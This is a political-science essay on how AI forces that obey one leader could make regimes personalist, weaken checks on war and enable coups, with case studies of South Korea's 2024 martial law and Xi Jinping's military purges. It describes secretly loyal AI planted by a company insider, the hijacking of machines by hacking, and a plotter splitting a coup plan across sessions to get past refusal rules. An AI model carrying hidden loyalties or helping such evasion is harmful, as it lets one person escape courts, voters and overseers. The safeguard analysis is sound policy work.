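Weeks raises a puzzle about her result. A ruler who does not suffer when his soldiers die should have less to lose from war, so opponents should take his threats more seriously than those of a leader who has to answer for casualties. She mentions the opposing argument that dictators who need their armies to control the population have a lot to lose by sending them abroad, but she doubts that personalists have more to lose from war than other leaders do.

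One solution is that impunity also makes it safer to bluff. In an invented example, an accountable leader has 100 quarrels with other states and would fight over 30 of them. Fear of punishment stops most of his bluffs, so he makes 40 threats, of which 75 per cent are serious. A personalist dictator would fight over 50 of his 100 quarrels, but he makes a threat in all of them because nobody will punish him for backing down, so only 50 per cent of his threats are serious. Suppose the threatened states can't tell which threats are serious, and give way only if at least 60 per cent of a leader's threats are. The accountable leader then gets his way 40 times without fighting, while the personalist fights 50 wars. The more dangerous leader can therefore also be the less credible one.

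If the accountable leader acquired obedient AI and no longer feared punishment for bluffing, he too could make a threat in every quarrel. Only 30 per cent of his threats would be serious, so targets would resist, and he would fight 30 wars where he had fought none, even if he were no more willing to fight than before. In the earlier bargaining examples, impunity alone did not cause a war between two well-informed states, but it can cause one when the target has to guess the leader's intentions.

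Leaders can also show that they are serious by moving 100,000 soldiers to a border and keeping them there through a winter. This is expensive, so a leader who does it probably cares about the issue. Machines that need no food or leave might be cheaper to deploy, and deploying them would then be weaker evidence that the leader cares.

Downes describes another signal, from Jessica Chen Weiss's research on China. An authoritarian government can allow protests against a foreign country even though the protesters might turn on the government itself. Taking that risk shows that it cares about the issue and would find it hard to back down. A ruler whose machines could clear the streets at any moment would be taking little risk, so foreign adversaries would learn less from the protests.

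### Promises a ruler can reverse

A state can believe a threat and still have good reason to resist it. Suppose a neighbour expects to lose 25 by fighting, and a ruler demands a province worth 20. Giving up the province is better than war if it settles the matter. But if there is a chance *b* that the ruler will come back with another demand of the same size, the neighbour loses 20 + 20*b* on average by conceding, which is more than 25 once *b* passes one in four. The neighbour might then choose to fight, which could partly explain why targets resist personalists so often.

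Weeks notes that a domestic audience can also punish a leader for breaking a promise to keep the peace, which gives other states a reason to trust the promise. Nobody in Iraq could punish Saddam Hussein this way. In 1975, as vice-president, he signed an agreement with Iran that settled their border along the Shatt al-Arab waterway. In September 1980, as president, he declared the agreement void and invaded Iran within days.

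Accountable governments break agreements too, and a new government may drop a treaty that its predecessor meant to keep. A ruler who stays in power for decades gives other states time to get to know him. According to Binghamton University, research by Licht found that rivals may probe new leaders, and that conflicts become less likely to escalate as each side learns what the other is willing to do. AI that kept a ruler in office would make these risky transitions rarer, but he could still change his mind.

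Dictators also have reason to distrust other states' promises. According to a Wilson Center publication, two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives. That description fits Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. A ruler who draws this lesson will be reluctant to give up a weapon in exchange for a guarantee.

### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

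*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) argues that personalist dictators are particularly likely to see nuclear weapons as a way to protect their regimes, and that they face fewer constraints in pursuing them. A longer draft of the article (Way and Weeks 2012) links this to coup-proofing. A ruler who is afraid to build a capable army can build a bomb instead, because scientists are less likely than generals to overthrow him. He also has nobody who can veto the expense. Kim Jong Il's North Korea spent heavily on its nuclear programme in the 1990s while many people starved.

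Way and Weeks's draft, which covers 1946 to 2009, uses two lists of nuclear weapons programmes. By one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years, compared with 2.7 per cent for all other regimes. By the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. Because these figures count years, they give extra weight to slow programmes such as Libya's, which lasted from 1970 to 2003 without producing a weapon.

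Way and Weeks therefore also examined the decision to start a nuclear weapons programme separately. In one model, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as others to start one in a given year. This evidence is thinner, because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some estimates are not statistically significant at the usual level.

A nuclear programme makes distrust of a ruler's promises more dangerous, because it gives his neighbours a reason to attack before he has a bomb. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it believed Saddam would use the reactor to make weapons.

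A ruler may also become more aggressive before he has a bomb. *When personalism matters* (2024) examines nuclear latency, having the technology to make bomb material without having a bomb. In its data for 1945 to 2000, latency raised the predicted chance that a state would start a dispute with a given other state in a given year from about 0.015 to 0.021 per cent. The increase was concentrated among personalists. On a personalism scale from 0 to 1, the effect was statistically detectable only above about 0.66, and only by a lenient standard.

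The study argues that a ruler who expects being close to a nuclear bomb to deter retaliation feels free to use force, and nobody around him can challenge that belief. It contrasts this with earlier research, which found that among leaders of states with latent nuclear capability, hawks were no more likely than doves to start disputes. These results suggest that the lack of constraints matters more than the leader's character, but a ruler who already expected a fight might have sought nuclear technology for that reason.

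In existing personalist dictatorships, leaders with capable and loyal AI forces would have less reason to build nuclear weapons as a substitute for an army. In other regimes, obedient AI might remove obstacles to a nuclear programme, because a general secretary or prime minister would have less to fear from colleagues who opposed the cost or the resulting sanctions.

### What opponents would conclude about a leader with obedient AI

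Opponents of dictators often hope that the soldiers won't fight, and tens of thousands of Iraqi troops did surrender in 1991. Machines that were certain to obey would remove that hope, which should make opponents more willing to settle, as long as they know what the machines can do. But this only makes it clearer that the leader is able to carry out a threat, and his opponent still has to guess whether he will give the order.

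A leader might try to remove that doubt by ordering his AI to attack automatically when an ultimatum expires. Snyder and Borghard recall Thomas Schelling's comparison with a game of chicken, in which a driver gains an advantage by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. A leader with obedient AI cannot commit himself in this way, because the AI would also obey an order to cancel the attack, and his opponent knows it. He would need a system that he could not call off, which would make his threats more believable but would start a war if he had misjudged his opponent.

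Obedient AI would also let a leader back down without fearing his colleagues, which would make some crises easier to end. But his threats would be less credible, so adversaries would resist more of them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* associates larger audience costs with more peace, which suggests that the loss of credibility matters more overall. However, that estimate comes from states whose leaders all depended on people.

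Opponents would react to a leader's impunity only if they knew about it. A prime minister who secretly gained control of AI forces might still benefit from his country's reputation, and his bluffs would work for a while. Once other states discovered the secret, they might also begin to doubt leaders who had no such AI. Even if a parliament could still dismiss its prime minister, foreign governments would no longer be sure that it could.

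Adversaries would also have fewer people from whom to learn a leader's plans. Goemans suggests that bosses such as Saddam and Stalin decide in such isolation that few others know their intentions, which leaves more room for miscalculation. A leader who plans a war with AI needs fewer officials to know about it, so fewer can leak the plan, resign in protest or argue with him where diplomats might hear of it. Surprise attacks would become easier, and other states would be more likely to misread how far he would go. States whose spies can break into the AI system might partly make up for this, since a single breach could expose the whole plan.

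AI bound by law or office could make promises more credible. A country could write a treaty into the rules its military AI follows, so that the machines would not cross a border unless parliament voted to allow it. The leader could not reverse the promise alone, and parliament could still punish him for bluffing. Foreign governments would need to check that the software running in the field was the version they had inspected, but a state might refuse a close enough inspection for fear of revealing how to defeat its forces.

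## Whether obedient AI would make every regime personalist

If AI that obeys the leader replaced the armed people who would enforce his removal, his colleagues would still have the right to remove him but no way to make him leave. In principle, any regime could become personalist this way without changing its constitution. But the leader would first have to get control of such AI, and the people who want to remove him might have their own.

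### How loyal AI could end a leader's dependence on people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They point out that even dictators depend on people who can refuse them. AI loyal to one leader could do all those people's work, letting him replace even the allies who helped him to power.

A president would not have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so an officer tempted by a coup assumes he would be alone. Suppose ten battalions are stationed near a capital, and each commander would obey an illegal order only if he expected at least four of the others to obey it. If they all expect the others to refuse, none of them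 will obey. But if four of the ten battalions are machines that are certain to obey the president, each of the other six commanders can count on those four, and all six may obey without the machines having to defeat anyone.

Machines could also end up obeying one person without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, and the problem becomes apparent only when he gives an illegal order.

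The machines might obey someone other than the head of state. An executive at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, including those the army later buys. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take control of machines officially under someone else's command. In either case, a country might gain an unchecked ruler who had never led a party, an army or a government.

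The argument about human refusal rests on a long record of coups that failed because soldiers would not take part. The forecast about machines has no such record because it concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber attack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligent AI, alongside the more familiar risk of AI taking over by itself.

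Forethought also warns that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could let its leaders control the rest of the world. We can't use the research on dictators and disputes to predict what would happen in that case, because no ruler in the data led a country so much stronger than every other.

### The eight questions of the personalism index

Wright's personalism index, which he tested against the record of disputes, combines the answers to eight yes/no questions about each autocracy in each year. These questions, paraphrased in the table, help specify what obedient AI would change.

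| Question | Effect of obedient AI on the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the leader personally control the security services? | Direct. The answer becomes yes once the services depend on machines that take his orders. |
| Has he created a new armed force loyal to himself? | Direct. An AI guard is such a force. |
| Does he imprison or kill officers without a fair trial? | Direct. He no longer needs some officers to arrest others, and has less to fear from their friends. |
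| Does he promote officers for loyalty or because they belong to his own group? | Possibly the reverse. He has less need of loyal officers. |
| Is the party's executive committee absent or a rubber stamp? | Indirect. Members who can't enforce a vote have little reason to oppose him. |
| Does he choose the committee's members? | Indirect. Nobody can stop him from replacing them. |
| Does access to high office depend on loyalty to him? | Indirect, for the same reason. |
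| Has he created a new party to support him? | None. |

A leader's guard could weaken a committee indirectly. Suppose six of an executive committee's eleven members want a new leader, but each knows that the leader's guard could arrest all six before a vote took effect. The first to speak would take a large risk for a small chance of success, so nobody speaks. The committee keeps its members and formal powers and continues to meet, but it approves whatever the leader proposes. An outside observer would see no change when the leader got his guard, and might take years to notice that the committee no longer decided anything.

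The personalism index could even understate the power of a leader with obedient AI. Past rulers promoted relatives and shot rivals because their officers could overthrow them. A ruler whose AI removes that threat can promote the best officers and has no need to purge the others, which lowers his score. He could be harder to remove than Saddam Hussein was and still score as much less personalist.

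This makes it harder to apply the dictatorship studies to AI. In the past, yes answers to the eight questions tended to occur together, because a leader who wanted to control the security services had to fill them with loyal people, and he had to control the party to appoint them. Obedient AI would let him control the security services without doing either. If personalists start disputes because nobody can remove them, a leader with an AI guard should behave as they do. If they start disputes because loyal but incompetent people surround them, he might not, since he could safely appoint competent ones. A single score that combines all eight answers can't show which part of personalism matters.

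The index covers only autocracies, but the same questions can be asked about an elected president. In most democracies today, the answer to nearly all of them would be no. Obedient AI would first change the answers to the three questions it affects directly, which concern the forces that enforce every other limit on the president.

### Who enforces a leader's removal

Military actors carried out just over half of the irregular removals of leaders in the Archigos data that Downes cites (260 of 501). The rest include removals by rebels, protesters and foreign armies, and the leader's own soldiers often contributed to these by fighting badly or standing aside. AI that obeyed the leader could block most of these kinds of removal.

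Most leaders of democracies leave office after an election or a vote in parliament, without any soldier having to act. South Korea is an example of what can happen when a president resists. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Of its 300 members, 190 got into the building and voted to end martial law, and the soldiers then withdrew. The special forces commander later testified that he had been ordered to drag the members out and had not done so. The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after his declaration. When investigators came to arrest him in January, his security service blocked them. They returned twelve days later, and most of the guards let them through. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

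The law provided for each of these steps, but two of them depended on armed people choosing not to do what Yoon wanted. Machines that obeyed only him would have kept the members out of the chamber and the investigators out of his residence. The court could still have ruled against him, but nobody would have carried out the ruling.

In a party regime, colleagues can vote the leader out, and Khrushchev's colleagues moved against him twice. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the party's top committee, wanted to remove him. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could decide. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sided with him and had military aircraft fly members to Moscow, where the Committee kept Khrushchev in office. By 1964 he had lost the support of both the Committee and the KGB, and he was removed. The vote and the armed services normally favour the same side in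 a party regime, because colleagues don't call a vote they can't enforce, so it is hard to say whether the vote or the loss of armed support brought him down.

AI bound by the party's rules would have had a clear answer about whom to obey in 1957 only because those rules gave the Central Committee the power to choose the first secretary. It would have kept obeying Khrushchev that year and stopped in 1964. Many party regimes have vaguer rules about who may dismiss the leader, and some leaders have kept them vague on purpose.

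In a junta, armed people remove the leader, so removal depends on their obedience more than in any other regime. But it may also be the hardest kind of removal for one man to prevent. Argentina's army, navy and air force each had its own commander. AI that obeyed Galtieri inside the army would have protected him from the generals who forced him out after the Falklands War, but Admiral Anaya could have had naval machines that obeyed only him. Each commander would then be safer from his own subordinates but no safer from the other commanders. Only an officer who controlled the machines of all three services would become a strongman.

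A junta whose members each had obedient AI forces might be more dangerous at home than past juntas. Conscripts from rival services may refuse to shoot at each other, which has ended some quarrels between commanders without much bloodshed. Obedient machines would fire when ordered, so a dispute over who leads could turn into a war between services.

These comparisons suggest that a party leader who already commands the armed forces has the shortest path to unchecked power. The armed forces have a single chain of command, and no independent court can stop him from deciding whom the AI obeys. An elected leader would have to get past more institutions to control the AI, and a junta's president would have to take control of it from other armed men. Once a leader controlled it, though, the type of regime would make little difference to how easily he could ignore a vote against him.

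### The same president with two kinds of AI

Whether obedient AI would make every regime personalist depends largely on whether the AI obeys the president personally or the office he holds. In a country that has replaced most of its soldiers with AI, the two kinds could act differently when the president gets into trouble.

| Event | AI bound by law or office | AI that obeys him alone |
|---|---|---|
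| He orders an air strike that the law lets him order | Carries it out | Carries it out |
| Parliament lawfully ends the operation | Stops | Continues until he stops it |
| A court forbids him to use force against protesters | Refuses the order | Uses force |
| He loses an election and refuses to leave | Obeys his successor once his term ends | Guards him in the palace |
| Courts and parliament disagree about who is president | Has to judge, or wait | Obeys him |

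The first row matters most for war. U.S. presidents have started many military operations without a vote in Congress, and in many of them lawyers could argue that the president had the authority. Neither kind of AI would resign in protest, ask for the order in writing or tell a senator. A president with AI bound by law would therefore meet less resistance than he does now. But he still has to face voters, and Congress can still impeach him. In Weeks's terms he has a domestic audience, so he doesn't fit the record of bosses and strongmen, even if he uses force somewhat more often than his predecessors.

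A president with his own obedient AI would be free of both the officials who can resist his orders and the domestic audience that can punish him. He would have the impunity of a personalist dictator, and perhaps more, because his guards, unlike a dictator's, could not change sides.

The last row is the weak point of AI bound by law. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, and has no general answer. A leader who knows that his machines follow the law has a reason to create such a crisis, for example by having friendly legislators declare an election void. Refusing to act would also favor him, because he stays in the palace if the machines guarding it do nothing until the dispute is settled.

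In Yoon's case, the outcome would have depended on what AI did before the Assembly voted. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly asks. AI that followed the constitution would have left the building after the vote. Before the vote, it would have had an hour or two to decide whether the declaration was valid and whether troops could lawfully close the building, and a wrong answer would have prevented the vote.

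Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This would avoid part of the problem, because the machines would not have to judge. Only the human army could respond to a rebellion, so a president would still need people to seize power at home, though he could use the machines freely abroad. The rule would protect people's ability to remove a leader, but not their ability to refuse his orders in war. The country would also have to keep a human army large enough to matter, which would be expensive if machines did everything else better.

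Binding AI to the law also works only if the leader can't rewrite the law by himself. In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Where a legislature is that compliant, AI that follows the law will do what the leader wants, just as AI that obeys him would.

### China under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping, who became China's leader in 2012, has gone a long way towards unchecked power without obedient AI, and Weeks's classification of his regime as a machine may no longer fit. He is widely expected to begin a fourth five-year term at the party congress in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

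The clearest evidence is in the armed forces. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands them. In 2022 the party named six generals to serve on it with him, and five have since been removed. The most important was Zhang Youxia, the son of a close friend of Xi's father and long seen as Xi's closest military ally. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. In September China said it had removed both over allegations of disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry 2026, *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*). The only general left beside Xi, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

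The purge goes far below the commission. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, describe a database of more than 100 senior officers whom Xi has purged, or may have purged, since 2022. It includes officers who have only disappeared from public view, so some entries are guesses. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, an essay collection from the think tank CSIS, Taylor Fravel compares the database with a directory of the roughly 176 top military posts and finds that the purges have affected about 52 per cent of them.

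The party's Central Committee, which could in theory replace Xi, met from 26 to 29 October 2026. *中共五中全會閉幕* (星島日報 [Sing Tao], 2026) reports that the meeting stripped 34 members and alternates of their seats, including Zhang Youxia and Liu. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 expulsions and notes that the meeting still left five of the commission's seven seats empty. The official communiqué, Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), records unanimous approval of the leadership's work and announces a new body of doctrine called Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building. Several of the index's questions now seem easy to answer for China. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) describes the commission as an extension of Xi's will and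 no longer a major forum for decisions.

Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official quoted by The Straits Times, rejects the idea that Xi has concentrated personal power and says the army has always been under the party's absolute leadership. Outsiders also can't see what happens in the Politburo. But James Char, a Singapore-based scholar, says that whoever controls the armed forces controls the party, and Xi has been able to dismiss five of his six top generals, including an old family friend, without any visible resistance. His position is not much like that of Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964.

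### What the purges are for

Xi's purges are probably motivated in part by fear that the army would refuse his orders. In June 1989 the party used the army to crush the protests around Tiananmen Square, after weeks of opposition from senior commanders and retired revolutionary generals. John Culver, writing in CSIS's collection, recalls that the leadership then replaced six of the seven regional commanders and cut the commission from ten members to four. He thinks Xi's purges go further and will make the army more likely to obey in a war or another crisis like that of 1989. Corruption alone is a less convincing explanation. Thomas Christensen, in the same collection, points out that the whole army has long been corrupt, and he gives more weight to the charge that Zhang had undermined the system that makes the chairman personally responsible for military decisions.

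Xi has been trying to get from people the reliability that obedient AI would provide, and he has lost competence in the process. Zhang, who fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam, was the most senior officer with combat experience. Fravel calculates that the purges have removed more than a third of the pool from which Xi would choose new top commanders, and officers normally serve three to five years at each grade before promotion.

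Bonny Lin finds signs of the damage in China's exercises around Taiwan. In 2024 China launched large exercises within three or four days of actions by Taiwan that it objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days to launch the April exercise and 12 to launch the December one. The April exercise was also smaller and less complex. But the delays might have had political reasons, and the December exercise went well, a week after Xi had appointed a new commander for the region. Routine activity did not suffer, as Chinese aircraft and ships operated around Taiwan at record levels in 2025.

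### What scholars infer about Taiwan

Most of the analysts expect the purges to make an invasion of Taiwan less likely for a few years. Christensen says that Xi has shown he doesn't trust his army, and that an invasion would be extremely complicated and impossible to present as a success if it failed. He thinks these obstacles apply less to a blockade, which China has practised, could do relatively easily and could call off while claiming to have taught Taiwan a lesson. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, says in The Cipher Brief's *China's Stunning Military Purge and What It Means for Taiwan* that any plans Xi had for 2027 are probably delayed.

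They worry more about the longer term. Joel Wuthnow, also in the CSIS collection, expects the next generation of generals to be better educated and more confident. But because they would owe their posts to Xi, they would be less able than Zhang's generation to resist him if he became too optimistic about a war. A more immediate concern, raised on Andrew Erickson's website (2026), is that the purges coexist with rapid growth in the forces China could use against Taiwan and may even speed up that growth.

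In China, Xi has weakened the people who could restrain him, which on Weeks's theory should make conflict more likely. He has also weakened the army, which makes a large war less attractive. Obedient and capable AI forces would let him escape restraint without weakening his military, and so would remove the main reason Christensen and Wilder give for expecting a delay.

Even so, China has not fought a war under Xi, and its growing pressure on Taiwan could come from its growing strength as easily as from Xi's personal power. Fourteen years in one country is too little evidence to tell which.

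Some in China's leadership may already see AI as a way round unreliable officers. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists at high rank, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. Lim found, however, that the army's own newspaper published 153 articles in 2025 insisting that a human commander has the final say over AI, up from 45 in 2018. The newspaper mostly argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Xi is free to ignore this argument, which Lim notes also protects officers' jobs.

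If Xi did get such AI, it would change his position at home less than it would have changed Khrushchev's, because Xi already faces fewer checks. AI that obeyed whoever held an office, rather than a particular person, might restore a check on him. The Central Committee formally chooses the chairman of the Central Military Commission. If the AI obeyed whoever the Committee chose, a majority of its members could dismiss Xi without first winning over the army, which his colleagues can't count on being able to do now. Xi would therefore have strong reason to refuse that kind of AI.

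### Rivals with AI of their own

Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and regional governors would have AI too, though arguments that it would leave a leader unchecked often assume that only he has it. AI could read every contract and order the government issues, flag when the president's guard buys more drones than it needs, and draft a legal challenge in minutes. Leaders often gather power through many small steps that nobody has time to examine, and this would make those steps harder to hide.

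AI advice would help an opposition less once the leader was ready to ignore the law. On the night of 3 December, members of South Korea's National Assembly needed to get into the building, and better legal advice would not have got them in. An opposition with brilliant AI advisers and no armed machines would be like a court whose rulings nobody enforces. Rival elites can therefore restrain a leader with obedient forces only if they control some of the country's forces or can stop the leader's from working.

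Forethought proposes several arrangements with this aim. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to work through them as he does now. Alternatively, large groups could act only when several people approved, and a court could veto unlawful orders. The state could buy from several suppliers that use different AI developers' systems, so that one corrupted system would not be enough for a coup. The machines could also have a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement.

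Suppose that three officials must approve any use of the machines inside the country, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an illegal order. If they decide independently, all three will agree in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the president chose all three for their loyalty, they might agree nearly every time. The rule's strength therefore depends on how the officials are appointed, so the index's question about whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader matters here too.

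Shared control also makes a military less effective, much as coup-proofing does, and a government at war would be under pressure to drop the safeguards. An enemy who captured the off-switch, or a plotter who held it, could also disarm the country.

Rapid technical change may be a problem for courts and parliaments in particular. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions keep working at their old speed. If progress were ten times faster, a court that took ten months to rule on who may command a new weapon would see about eight years' worth of technical change at today's pace before it ruled, while a leader can give an order in a minute. AI could help judges read and write faster, but hearings, appeals and elections take time for good reasons.

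The outcome also depends on whether the leader's AI is much better than everyone else's. Forethought worries that only a few officials might be allowed to use the strongest systems, for security reasons, and recommends sharing the strategic ones with all political parties. A legislature's experts could probably find hidden loyalties in the machines the army buys if the gap is small, but probably not if it is several years.

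### Developers who build in refusal

AI companies could also make their systems refuse to help users seize power. Such systems would not be obedient AI in the sense used here, and a leader who had only these systems would still depend on people. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse requests to circumvent security or insert secret loyalties.

Some companies had written rules of this kind by 2026. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Like Forethought, it argues that seizing power used to require the cooperation of many people and that replacing them with AI could remove a check. To judge legitimacy, it asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by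 a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ruled out using them for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes.

Such rules work best against obvious requests. A plotter would do better to split his plan across sessions, asking one for a patrol schedule around the parliament, another for the home addresses of its members and a third for a statement about restoring order. Each request could come from an honest security officer. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log requests and review them for patterns across many sessions. A leader could also argue openly, with his own AI's help, that his coup defends the constitution against other people's coups.

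The rules also don't cover every model a company makes. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company has specialised models that don't fully fit it. A leader who wanted to hold power by force would find specialised systems the most useful.

Governments have reasons to dislike the conditions that AI suppliers set. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put language permitting "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. When Anthropic refused to give up its exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The dispute suggests that a government can punish a supplier or find another one if it can't change the supplier's terms. That would weaken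 Forethought's argument that terms of service would be hard for a power-seeking leader to remove because a government can't alter them by itself.

The department has a serious argument. Voters elect the president and Congress, not the managers of an AI company, and a company that can veto military operations also has a kind of unchecked power. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" doesn't ensure that the AI is bound by law, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the AI doesn't check their answer. This may make no visible difference in an ordinary year, but in a crisis like Yoon's it would leave the judgement to the people around the president.

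Refusal by a few American companies would protect mainly the countries that buy from them. Forethought acknowledges that further training can undo a model's rules, and anyone with a copy of a model can train it further. A dictatorship that builds its own systems can leave the rules out from the start. Personalist rulers would have the least trouble getting AI that obeys them, because no legislature, court or supplier at home could insist on anything else. Party leaders like Xi would come next, while a democratic leader would first have to defeat or deceive many people.
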